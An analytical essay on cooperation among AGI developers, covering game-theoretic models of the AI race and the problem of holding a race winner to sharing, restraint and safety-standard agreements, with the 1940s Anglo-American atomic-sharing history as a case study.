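# Cooperation problems among AGI developers: holding a race winner to earlier agreements and dealing with those who do not cooperate

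## What developers would agree on, and who counts as a winner or a non-cooperator

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people. Several companies are trying to build one, and governments have a growing stake in which country gets there first. A developer is a company, or a state running its own project, that builds the most capable AI systems. Before anyone wins the race, developers could promise one another to go slowly, keep to safety standards or share the gains. Such a promise is an original agreement. The winner may no longer have a reason to honour it, and some actors may break it early or never sign it.

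The Prague company GoodAI raised both problems in 2017. On 29 May, the AI Roadmap Institute, which GoodAI founded, held a workshop on how to keep AGI research from becoming a race. Afanasjeva, Feyereisl and colleagues (2017) reported the results in *Avoiding the Precipice* and warned that a winner-takes-all race could give the leading players reasons to skimp on safety and "to defy established agreements". They published two roadmaps, one for the years before AGI and one that starts when a hypothetical first company, C1, already has an AGI. The second roadmap branches according to C1's choices and how the other main actors respond.

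GoodAI's founder, Rosa (2017), then asked two questions: how to give the winner an incentive to obey original agreements, and "How can we guarantee a safe future if there are unknown non-cooperators?" A second workshop, in Tokyo that October, again included both. GoodAI ran a prize round on these questions from January to May 2018. According to GoodAI's *Solving the AI Race*, the round drew 59 entries, and six winners shared $15,000 from GoodAI. The winning ideas included self-regulation by developers and a guild of AI engineers. The judges concluded that no entry was a complete and robust solution.

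### The race at the end of 2026

Three American companies are in the lead, with small gaps between them: Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Google. In *AI*, a newsletter's scoreboard of the industry, Parekh (2026) gave Anthropic and OpenAI the same score for their models and judged them about even overall. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the leading American companies are usually a few months apart, according to the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿 (*刚刚，Claude 宣布推迟新模型训练，ChatGPT 也开始劝大家别卷了*, 2026).

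Among states, the contest is between the United States and China, and the size of the American lead depends on how it is measured. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the real American advantage is having about nine times China's computing power for AI, rather than a few months' lead in research. The lead is short when measured in time. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks that making advanced AI safe would take many years of slower development, and that the United States is nowhere near that far ahead.

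Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argued in *Against racing to AGI* that there was not yet a true race to AGI, because governments invested little in the most advanced systems, talent still moved between rival laboratories and countries, and many leading developers published their models' weights (the trained numbers that make a model work). That was a fair point about states in mid-2025, but it is harder to maintain about companies now. OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed training new models in the autumn of 2026, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Both have also acknowledged that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage, which implies that other developers are still racing.

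The largest prize for coming first would be a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so great that its holder could dominate all rivals together. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who popularised the term, had "complete world domination" in mind. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, those who expect such an advantage reason that AGI would automate most labour, including research. Large numbers of AGI systems working together would then speed up economic and technological progress, and a lead in both would bring military superiority. This is why people who otherwise want to go slowly care so much about who wins. Announcing Anthropic's delay, Amodei wrote that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first" (quoted in Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). For a company, the prize may be more modest: a market to itself, and AI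 systems that help it build their successors before anyone else can catch up.

### Restraint, standards and sharing

An agreement on restraint obliges its parties to slow down or stop. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposes that AI companies in democratic countries agree on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, though some forms of this are legally difficult and would need government support.

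An agreement on standards sets what a developer must do before it trains or releases models, such as letting outsiders test them, without limiting how fast it develops them. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the heads of OpenAI, proposed shared safety standards in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. These would become such an agreement if OpenAI's rivals agreed to them.

An agreement on sharing divides the gains from the race, whether profits, access to the system, or a say in how its owner uses it. The standard example is the windfall clause, a company's binding promise to give away a share of its profits above an extraordinarily high level. One treaty can combine several kinds of agreement. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the nuclear powers share civilian technology, and in return other states agree not to acquire nuclear weapons.

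Developers would have to keep these promises at different times. Restraint applies during the race, when every party still has rivals close enough to retaliate by breaking their own promises. Standards apply to each new model, including the AGI itself, whose tests a developer would be most tempted to skip. Sharing applies only after the race, because there is nothing to share before then. By that point, the winner is the one that has to share, and nobody can threaten to overtake it. Sharing is therefore most exposed to the commitment problem, in which a deal that would benefit everyone fails because one party will later gain by breaking it and cannot prove now that it won't. The Prague workshop likewise separated a pre-AGI era from a post-AGI era, and it spent most of its effort on the first, reasoning that prevention is better than cure.

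The distinction is not exact. Altman and Brockman also want limits on how far superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, may surpass people. These limits would still apply to a developer that had already won. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) quotes OpenAI's 2018 promise to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first. That promise would apply just before the race ended, to a developer that was losing.

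### Winners, defectors and holdouts

A race winner is the developer whose lead is so large that rivals can no longer catch up or compel it by ordinary means, such as competition, lawsuits or trade sanctions. This excludes war, so a race winner may still be vulnerable to military attack and need not have a decisive strategic advantage. If the winner is a company, its government can still tax, regulate or seize it, but a state has no such authority above it.

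A defector is an actor that signed an agreement and breaks it, openly or in secret. A holdout is one that never signed, whether it is reckless or simply thinks the terms unfair. The term "non-cooperating actor" covers both, but only a defector has broken a promise, and this affects what others may fairly do in response. A party that leaves by an exit clause in the agreement counts as a holdout from the day it leaves. If a developer slows down unilaterally, as Anthropic did in November 2026, a rival that carries on is not a defector, because it never agreed to slow down.

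These definitions need testing on hard cases, such as a lead of three months. At the end of 2026 that is the ordinary distance between leading companies, and it makes none of them a winner. Rosa, Afanasjeva and Millership, reporting on the Tokyo workshop, reserved "winner takes all" for an actor that is years ahead. But a lead measured in months doesn't show how much more capable the leader is. If capability, on some scale, doubles once a year, a company three months ahead is about 19 per cent more capable than its rival. If AI systems speed up AI research until capability doubles every month, the same lead makes it eight times as capable. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, is right to press anyone who speaks of leading in AI to say on which capabilities, by how much and for how long.

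Even a wide gap may not last. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that any single step up in capability brings dominance; a developer might need to be at level 30 while its rivals are at level 15. Rivals can shrink such a gap by theft. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum placed AI companies at two or three on a five-step security scale, where only the top step keeps out the best-resourced state attackers. A rival state that believed it was about to lose might also sabotage the leader or bomb its data centres. So a developer counts as a winner only when its rivals are far behind and are also unable to use theft, sabotage or attack to get back into the race, or unwilling to accept the consequences of trying.

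If two developers reach AGI together and neither can pull ahead of the other, neither has won. Each can still retaliate, so an agreement between them remains roughly as enforceable as before. Rosa and colleagues called this path co-evolutionary and compared it to the early space race between the Soviet Union and the United States. But the pair may be too far ahead for anyone else to retaliate against them. A promise to share with the rest of the world then depends on the two developers, who might find it convenient to abandon it together.

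A government may also take over a company that has signed. This is plausible, since in most of the games that *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) describes, states raced one another through companies. The sensible rule is to treat whoever controls the company as the developer, which means the state from the day of the takeover. If the state adopts the company's promises, it becomes a party to the agreement. If it disowns them, it is a holdout, because it never signed anything, even though it now owns what a signatory built. The other signatories are worse off in both cases, because there is no longer a government above the developer that can hold it to the agreement.

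The last hard case is a developer that publishes its model's weights. Anyone with enough chips can then run the model and build on it, so having that model doesn't make the publisher a winner, however good it is. Whoever has the most chips may still get more out of it than others, since, as Parrack points out, more computing power means more AI researchers and AI workers running at once. Publishing the weights fulfils a promise to share access, but if the developer had also agreed to keep safeguards on its models, it permanently breaks that agreement, because nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied. If the publisher is a holdout, the other holdouts can use its model too.

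### The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game

Much of the dispute about whether agreements can work at all can be reduced to two small games. In each, players A and B either hold back or race. The first number in each table cell is the outcome's value to A, and the second is its value to B. The numbers for both games come from work on races between states.

The first game is the prisoner's dilemma, with the payoffs that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use to represent the case for racing:

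| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. So A races whatever B does, and B reasons the same way. Both racing is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. Each side gets 2, though both would have got 3 by holding back.

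Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, think this is the wrong game. A race to superintelligence, they argue, could provoke a war, produce a system that nobody controls, or hand a few people overwhelming power inside the winning country. A state that understood this would not want to race against a rival that was holding back. The result is an assurance game, also called a trust dilemma or stag hunt, in which each side prefers to cooperate if it trusts that the other will:

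| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now A does best to hold back if B holds back (10 against 2) and to race if B races (1 against 0). There are two Nash equilibria, one with both holding back and one with both racing, and which one the players reach depends on trust. If A thinks B will hold back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 10*p* to A and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. A should therefore hold back if *p* exceeds one ninth, or about 11 per cent. This threshold is low largely because holding back together is worth 10 to A. If it were worth 3, *p* would have to exceed one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, no amount of trust is enough, because holding back is worth 3*p* and racing is worth 2 + 2*p*, which is always more.

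Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum try to turn the first game into something like the second by correcting the payoffs. They lower the value of mutual racing from 2 to 1 because of the catastrophic risks, and the value of racing alone from 4 to 3 because being first may not bring dominance. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. This is true only in the narrow sense that racing is no longer better whatever the rival does. If the rival holds back, racing and restraint are tied at 3, but if the rival races, racing is still better, so a developer with any doubt about its rival would race. Their argument therefore needs their further claim that cooperation brings substantial benefits of its own. If it does, mutual restraint is worth more than 3 and the game is an assurance game.

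The game that developers are playing therefore depends on the size of the payoffs, and it can change from year to year. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models this with two states that race or pause. Its variables are the gap in capability, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from an uncontrolled system and uncertainty about the technology. The prisoner's dilemma is the safer assumption for anyone designing an agreement because, as *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* notes, any change to the payoffs that solves it would also solve a stag hunt.

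Repetition can be one such change. When the same players face a prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, each can punish a breach in a later round, and cooperation may become the better choice. Developers are in roughly that position during the race, as they build one model after another. But a promise to share the winnings must be kept after the last round, when the loser has already held back and has little left to retaliate with.

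## Why a winner might not keep its word

After the race, the losers depend on the winner's goodwill. The case for expecting the winner to break its promise doesn't require the winner to be wicked or the losers to be paranoid. It has four steps:

1. Winning the race shifts power to the winner.
2. The shift takes away the means by which the losers could have enforced the agreement.
3. A winner that gains by breaking the agreement then breaks it.
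4. The other developers foresee this during the race and refuse to restrain themselves.

The fourth step causes harm before anyone has won. Even if the winner would have been generous, the other developers have to decide whether to hold back before they can find out. They need a credible commitment, a promise they can believe because the developer making it either could not break it or would lose more than it gained by doing so.

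### Rising powers and rulers

Political scientists developed this argument to explain wars. War is costly, so there should always be some settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, gave two main reasons why rational states may still fail to reach one. They have private information about their strength and resolve, which they are tempted to misrepresent, and they may be unable to commit themselves to a deal. He compares the second problem to that of two gunslingers who both prefer peace to a gunfight, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise to leave the other alone. Meeting repeatedly does not help, because a dead victim cannot punish a broken promise.

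Fearon's model of a rising state is closer to the AGI case. States A and B divide something valuable in every period. If they fight, A wins with probability *p*₁ now and with a higher probability, *p*₂, from the next period on. A can offer B everything in the first period. After that, A will demand as much as its new strength allows, leaving B only just willing to accept. B therefore compares attacking now with one good period followed by endless worse ones. If *c* is B's cost of fighting and δ is the weight that both states give to the next period relative to the present one, B attacks when

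δ*p*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*(1 − δ)²

Roughly, B attacks if its expected decline is large compared with the losses it would suffer in a war. A's character does not affect this. Fearon assumes that each state understands the other's motives perfectly and that those motives never change. His example is Russia, whose army was growing before 1914. Its leaders might have wished to promise Austria-Hungary that they would not push too hard in the Balkans later, but the promise would have been so obviously unenforceable that it was not worth proposing.

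Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, found the same mechanism behind preventive wars, coups and long civil wars. The parties are dividing a stream of benefits and cannot commit to future divisions. Each can use some form of power to lock in a share, but doing so destroys part of the benefits, and the balance of power changes over time. A deal fails when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the bargaining surplus, which is what remains after each side gets what it could secure on its own.

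In Powell's version of the rising-state model, a very patient declining state fights if Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*, where Δ is the increase in its rival's chance of winning and *d* is the fraction of the prize that war destroys. If war destroys a fifth of the prize, the state fights when the increase is more than 25 percentage points. If war destroys half or more, no increase is large enough. A nuclear war would destroy far more than half, so by this reasoning a state that expected to lose the race to AGI should not start one. But a developer that would never fight over AGI may still refuse to slow down, because it can also lock in a share by continuing to race, which wastes much less than war even after counting the added risk of an accident.

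The economist Daron Acemoglu applied the same idea to rulers in *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* (2003). He argues that contracts cannot bind a ruler, because the ruler is the one who enforces them and can use that power to undo any agreement later. The Coase theorem holds that people who can bargain freely and enforce their contracts will reach an efficient outcome, whoever starts with the rights. If this applied to politics, a ruler would choose the policies that make society richest and take a payment in return. But citizens cannot make binding promises either, since they cannot credibly commit to keep paying a ruler who has given up power.

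A state that wins the race would be in the ruler's position towards everyone else. *The Political Coase Theorem* provides some experimental support for this account. In its laboratory games, players reached better outcomes when they had more ways to commit, even if some players had more of these than others. The uneven case is relevant here because an agreement to share mainly has to bind the winner. The evidence is limited, though, because no laboratory can offer a prize that puts one player beyond the reach of all the others.

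### A prize of 100 and a debt of 40

Suppose that the prize is worth 100 and the winner has promised 40 of it to its rivals. If it breaks the promise, the rivals have a probability *p* of imposing a loss of 80 on it, which they might do by cutting off its chips and customers, suing, or getting a government to act. A winner that cares only about its own gains gets 60 if it keeps the promise and an average of 100 − 80*p* if it breaks it. It therefore keeps the promise if 80*p* is at least 40, which means *p* is at least 0.5.

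| Chance that rivals can punish (*p*) | Keeps the promise | Breaks the promise | What the winner does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 | 28 | Pays |
| 0.5 | 60 | 60 | Is indifferent, so the promise just holds |
| 0.2 | 60 | 84 | Breaks the promise |

The problem is that *p* changes over time. Developers sign the agreement when they are close together in the race and *p* is, say, 0.9, but the 40 is due after one of them has won, when *p* may be 0.2. Even if they were all sincere when they signed, they could all have worked out that the promise would fail.

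The winner will pay at most 80*p*, which is 72 when *p* is 0.9 and 16 when *p* is 0.2. Rivals could therefore have believed a promise of 16 even with a weak enforcer. The loss that rivals can impose may also shrink, and once it is below 40, the winner breaks its promise of 40 even if punishment is certain.

The prize may also grow. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They point out that sums that look very large today might seem trivial after massive economic growth. If the prize grew to 10,000 and the winner owed 40 per cent of it, or 4,000, a penalty of 80 would hardly matter. The general difficulty, which they call the power shift problem, is that the parties have to design a penalty before the win that will be large enough for the world after it.

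### Four ways a promise can fail

In the example, the winner knows what it owes and can pay, but prefers not to. It breaks the agreement because it gains by doing so, so the natural remedy is a larger or more certain penalty.

A winner may also sincerely reinterpret its promise. An agreement to share has to state when the obligation begins, and "once one of us has AGI" is a matter of judgement. The winner can nearly always find some intellectual task at which its system is still worse than people, and conclude that the system is not yet AGI. Or it may accept that it has AGI but decide that sharing is now unsafe, because the recipients could misuse the system or lose control of it. It might be right, but a dishonest winner would give the same reasons, and outsiders would struggle to tell the difference because they would know less about the system. Heavier penalties are of limited use against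 a winner that sincerely believes it owes nothing. It would help more to define precisely when the obligation begins and have an outside judge decide whether that point has been reached.

Some winners will be unable to keep their promises. A company cannot keep its promise if its government seizes the project, and no developer can if it loses control of the AI. Katzke and Futerman argue that AI would bring a decisive military advantage only if its capabilities grew extremely fast, and that this is also when the theoretical risk of losing control is highest. The losers would therefore depend most on the winner's promise after the kind of victory that is most likely to leave nobody able to keep it.

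Finally, the winner's leadership may change. Standard models of signalling between states assume that a state has a fixed character, but Patell and Guest note that officials are replaced and that those who remain change their minds, which they call the type shift problem. Rivals may also expect a government to become more aggressive as it nears dominance, since none of its officials will have held so much power before. A company's board can likewise replace a chief executive who made a promise with one who regrets it.

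### Would the lead be decisive?

The first step of the argument is the most disputed. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* estimates that a country which develops superintelligence alone is more than 50 per cent likely to gain a decisive strategic advantage. By definition, other countries could not hold a country with such an advantage to earlier treaties. Katzke and Futerman argue that a decisive military advantage would require capability to leap forward too quickly for other states to keep up or intervene in time, and the winner to be able to undermine its rivals' nuclear deterrents. They assume for the sake of argument that both conditions can be met, but do not claim that they will be.

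Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt the first condition, partly because rivals could steal models or sabotage data centres. Citing research on earlier general-purpose technologies, they also suggest that military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, and that slow progress in robotics may make these hard to produce quickly. They mention evidence that adding computing power and data brings diminishing returns, which would make it easier to catch up than to pull ahead, especially as followers can train their own models on the leader's outputs. They concede that AI systems which keep finding better algorithms might escape these limits, and call the size of a possible lead an open question.

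Fearon disputes the second condition in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. He argues that AGI is unlikely to end the vulnerability of large countries to nuclear attack. To escape it, the winner would need either a first strike that disarmed its enemy or a nearly perfect defence. A first strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and buried weapons at the same time. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody can rehearse, so even a superintelligent planner could not know its chance of success. The other country can add decoys, and if the winner's missile defences became excellent, it could smuggle small nuclear devices into the winner's cities. Fearon's example is North Korea, which has a tiny economy compared with America's but which the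 United States can neither invade safely nor force to give up its nuclear weapons.

These are strong reasons to doubt that a winner could conquer a nuclear power, so a promise not to conquer one may be enforceable. A promise to share is harder to enforce. A threat of nuclear retaliation is believable when a state's survival is at stake, because the state then cares more about the outcome than its attacker does. Nobody would believe a loser that threatened nuclear war over 40 per cent of the winner's AI profits, particularly as the winner could retaliate in kind. A winner can therefore be free to break a promise to share even if it is well short of a decisive strategic advantage. In the example, its rivals only have to be unable to impose an expected loss of 40. Most states and all companies also have no nuclear weapons.

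### A company has a government above it

If the winner is a company, its rivals may be able to leave enforcement to its government. The American government showed some of its power over developers in its 2026 dispute with Anthropic. Anthropic had sought assurances that the government would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers the Pentagon considers a security danger. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two to one, and on 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, as The Next Web (2026) reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*.

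In August, a federal court in California ruled against a parallel designation made under a different law, finding it to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*). The appeals court's majority, however, accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, and its ruling still stood in mid-November.

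So a government can seriously harm a leading developer, within limits that courts set. But in this dispute the government punished the developer for insisting on restraints that the government opposed. A government enforces the promises it likes, so if an American company had promised to share its AGI with a Chinese rival, the American government would be more likely to forbid the sharing than to compel it. Even a government that wanted to enforce an agreement might hesitate once it depended on the winner. In 2026 it could turn to other leading companies for similar models, but it would lose that option once one company had won the race.

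Government enforcement is therefore most plausible when the agreement is between companies in the same country and that country's government supports it. There is no such enforcer when the party breaking the agreement is a state.

### Reputation, staff and conscience

A winner may have reasons of its own to keep its word. In the example with *p* at 0.2, the expected penalty is 16 and the debt is 40, so the winner would still keep its promise if its reputation, staff and conscience were together worth at least 24 to it, which is conceivable. Patell and Guest think that even a dominant United States would lose something by ruling as a tyrant when it could have outgrown its adversaries. But they think this loss is probably too small to make a promise credible on its own. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the country gained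 by it. Other states normally punish a cheat by changing how they deal with it, but the winner may no longer need them.

While a company depends on its employees, they can put pressure on it to keep its promises by resigning, refusing to cooperate or going to the press. But AGI could replace most of them, so they would lose much of their leverage just when the company was due to keep its word. Even before AGI, concern for reputation has not always been enough. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite press reports that OpenAI broke a commitment to give a safety team, which it disbanded in 2024, a fifth of the computing power it had secured. At that time OpenAI had strong rivals and good reason to care what its staff and the public thought.

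Conscience is harder to dismiss, since some leaders would keep a promise even at great loss to themselves, but others have to recognise those leaders in time. Patell and Guest explain why sacrifices made during the race may not reveal who can be trusted. A state that plans to dominate others after winning has even more to gain from being left alone until then, so it will make any sacrifice that an honest state would make to look restrained. If the loss is the same whatever the state does later, it does not change what the state will want to do once it has won. Rivals therefore learn little from sacrifices made before the race ends, unless those sacrifices leave the future winner with something to lose.

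### Sharing when rich

A winner could also be so rich that sharing would barely reduce its welfare. Economists often measure welfare as the logarithm of wealth, to reflect that extra money matters less the richer someone is. On that measure, giving up 40 lowers the welfare of a winner with 100 by ln(100/60), or about 0.51, but lowers that of a winner with 10,000 by only ln(10,000/9,960), or about 0.004. Even a faint sense of obligation might then be enough to make the richer winner share. This is a good reason to expect a very rich winner to make some gifts, and perhaps to make sure that nobody starves.

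It does much less for an agreement that promises a percentage. Giving up 40 per cent of 10,000 lowers the winner's utility by 0.51, exactly as much as giving up 40 per cent of 100. The losers may also want access to the AGI, or a say in how it is used, more than they want money. Granting either would take away some of the winner's power and might create new rivals, and greater wealth does not make that easier to accept. A winner might willingly send large payments abroad but refuse to share the AGI or control over it, which would leave the losers at its mercy.

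### What the others foresee

The fourth step assumes that the other developers see all this coming, but they would be unsure whether a decisive advantage was possible, who would get it and what the winner would do with it. Patell and Guest regard this uncertainty as the best hope for promises between states. An adversary needs complete reassurance only if it is certain it will be dominated. If it merely suspects this, a promise it half believes may be enough to prevent a war, and if it expects to catch up eventually, the promise has to last only until then.

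Uncertainty can also make matters worse, because a state reacts to what it fears the winner might do. In another chapter of Kreps and colleagues' collection, Karl Mueller stresses that leaders act on their beliefs about AGI, correct or not. Even if a disarming first strike is a fantasy, fear of one could provoke an attack. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that otherwise responsible actors could cut corners because they worry that a winner might turn its lead into a decisive advantage. Developers may therefore act on their doubts about the winner's promise without being certain that the winner will break it. How much doubt they can tolerate depends on what they would gain by racing, which can be calculated using formal models of the race.

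### Britain and the American bomb

The closest historical case is the American promise to share atomic research with Britain. In the summer of 1941, British scientists were ahead in working out how to build a uranium bomb. That October, President Franklin Roosevelt suggested that the two countries coordinate their work or even do it jointly, and the British responded coolly. A year later the much larger American project had overtaken theirs, and in January 1943 the Americans cut off most of the information they had been sharing. Winston Churchill, the British prime minister, spent the next months trying to restore the exchange.

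Churchill secured the Quebec Agreement on 19 August 1943. In it, he and Roosevelt promised that their countries would never use the atomic bomb against each other, and would not use it against anyone else or share information about it with others without each other's consent. They also set up a joint committee in Washington and arranged for their scientists to exchange information. The terms reflected Britain's weaker position, since they let the US president decide what commercial advantages Britain would receive after the war. Leading British scientists then moved to North America to join the project.

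The Quebec Agreement contained little about sharing research after the war. Roosevelt and Churchill filled that gap in September 1944 with an aide-mémoire (a short written record of their agreement) at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, New York. Full collaboration for military and commercial purposes was to continue "after the defeat of Japan unless and until terminated by joint agreement", so on paper the United States could not end it alone.

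Roosevelt died in April 1945, and British voters removed Churchill from office in July. The American officials who dealt with the bomb could not find their copy of the aide-mémoire, which someone had misfiled among naval papers, so the British had to send them a photocopy. In November 1945 the new leaders, Harry Truman and Clement Attlee, signed a statement with Canada in favour of "full and effective cooperation". When Britain then asked for help with building its own atomic plant, Truman replied in April 1946 that the statement did not oblige the United States to provide it. On 1 August he signed the Atomic Energy Act, usually called the McMahon Act after the senator who sponsored it, which made it a crime to give atomic secrets to any foreign country, including Britain. Hardly anyone in Congress knew about the wartime promises, and McMahon reportedly told Churchill years later that there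 would have been no such Act if Congress had known.

All four kinds of failure appear in this story. The United States gained by keeping its monopoly. Truman read "full and effective cooperation" narrowly, perhaps sincerely. The leaders who had made the promise were gone, and once the Act was in force, a president who wanted to honour it would have needed Congress to change the law. Britain could not impose much of a penalty either, since in the summer of 1946 it was waiting for Congress to approve a $3.75 billion loan. It did have some influence over uranium from the Belgian Congo, but it had to use this to bargain for cooperation it had already been promised. In January 1948 it gave up much of its share of the ore, and its right to veto American use of the bomb, in return for limited information.

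The case is weaker evidence that winners *must* break their promises. Two leaders had made this promise in secret, without a vote in Congress, and one side had lost its copy. A public treaty approved by the Senate would have been harder to ignore and might have held. The United States also kept the most important promise, never to use the bomb against Britain, although it had little temptation to attack an ally. China and the United States could not rely on such a friendship in a race to AGI.

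The analogy fails most clearly on whether the losers could catch up. An AGI could help build its successors and so widen the winner's lead, whereas an atomic bomb does not help its owner invent better bombs. The American monopoly ended when the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, and Britain tested its own in October 1952. Britain had time to recover its bargaining power. Congress relaxed the McMahon Act after Britain tested a hydrogen bomb in November 1957 and the Soviet Union alarmed Congress by launching the first satellite. In July 1958, twelve years after the Act was passed, the American and British governments signed a new agreement to share nuclear weapons information.

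## How doubt about the winner's promise drives the race

A developer has much less to fear from coming second if it expects a decent share of the prize anyway, so it can be more careful. Researchers have built several formal models of this pressure, and in most of them a promise to share the prize makes the race safer if developers believe the winner will keep it. The models differ on whether fear of a catastrophe could restrain developers without such a promise.

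### Enmity between teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents one of the first models, in which *n* teams, which could be companies or states, compete to build the first AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and μ, then chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. When μ is large, teams differ a lot in capability and gain relatively little by taking fewer precautions.

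Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its "enmity", or how much it minds another team winning. A team does not care who wins if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Taking the win from another team is worth *se* to it, because the AI works with probability *s* either way and the team prefers its own success by *e*. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which have a probability of 1/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, so that *se*/μ = 1/*n*. The Nash equilibrium is therefore

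*s* = μ/(*en*)

or complete safety if this comes to more than 1.

A promise to share works by lowering enmity, *e*. Suppose there are three teams, μ is 1, and the winner has promised its rivals 40 of the earlier prize of 100. If everyone expects the winner to keep it all, *e* is 1, each team chooses a safety level of one third, and the chance of disaster is 67 per cent. If everyone is sure that the winner will pay, it keeps 60 and each loser gets 20. A loser then gets a third as much as the winner, so *e* falls to two thirds and the chance of disaster to 50 per cent. If the teams think there is a 50 per cent chance that the winner will pay, it keeps 80 on average and each loser gets 10. Then *e* is seven eighths and the chance of disaster is 62 per cent, which is less than a third of the reduction they would get if they were sure of payment.

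These figures assume that the teams care only about money and that a disaster is no worse for them than getting nothing. If a disaster were nine times as bad as winning is good, *e* would be only 0.1 even without sharing, and all three teams would choose complete safety. In this model, fear of disaster restrains developers just as sharing does. But enmity can also come from dislike of what a rival would do with its AI, and money may not help much with that. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could build trust, share discoveries, agree on common aims or merge.

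Merging would also reduce the number of teams. With *e* and μ both at 1, the chance of disaster is 50 per cent with two teams and 80 per cent with five. But having more teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and skill counts for a lot, because only weak teams then take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

The teams are safest when they know least. With three teams, *e* at 1 and μ at 2, the chance of disaster is 33 per cent if nobody knows anything, 50 per cent if each team knows its own capability, and 53 per cent if everyone knows everyone's. When everyone's capability is known, the leader can be only as cautious as its lead over the second team allows, and close rivals push each other to take risks. This is a problem for any agreement that relies on inspections, because inspectors checking that developers keep their word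 may also reveal how close the race is. When enmity is low and skill matters little, however, full knowledge can be safer than private knowledge. Armstrong and colleagues also acknowledge that secrecy can make agreements harder to reach.

The model is very simple. Teams choose their safety level once, cannot invest to improve their capability, and cannot stay out of the race. Naudé and Dimitri (2018), in *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence*, let teams stay out of a contest in which every entrant pays for its research whether or not it wins. In their model, only the most competitive teams enter, so Naudé and Dimitri expected the number of serious racers to stay small.

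### When the catastrophe cancels out

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a much bleaker conclusion about fear. Two players, which Tan mostly treats as states, are each able to deploy an AGI. The first to do so is the leader and the other is the follower. Their payoffs depend on five quantities:

- *V* is the value of a safe AGI.
- *S* is the follower's share of that value. The leader keeps 1 − *S*.
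- π is the probability that the AGI is safe.
- *D* is the loss that each player suffers if the AGI causes a catastrophe.
- *I* is the leader's cost of deploying the AGI.

The leader can expect (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*, and the follower can expect *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*. The catastrophe term, (1 − π)*D*, is the same in both because the follower cannot escape a catastrophe that the leader causes, so it cancels out when a player compares leading with following. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) restates the two thresholds that follow from this comparison.

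The preemption threshold is the value of *V* above which a player would rather lead than follow:

*I* / ((1 − 2*S*)π)

The survival threshold is the value above which the leader expects to gain from deploying at all:

(*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / ((1 − *S*)π)

Suppose *I* is 1, π is 0.8, *D* is 10 and the follower gets nothing. The preemption threshold is then 1.25 and the survival threshold is 3.75. When *V* is between the two, players deploy at an expected loss. If *V* is 2, for example, the leader expects to lose 1.4 and the follower 2, so each player would rather be the one to deploy. Tan calls this range the suicide region.

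Doubling *D* to 20 leaves the preemption threshold at 1.25 but raises the survival threshold to 6.25. A worse catastrophe therefore doesn't make players more cautious, and only adds to the cases in which they deploy at a loss. Tan infers that a limited AI disaster would not slow the race by itself. It might convince everyone that *D* is larger than they thought, but each would still rather lead than follow.

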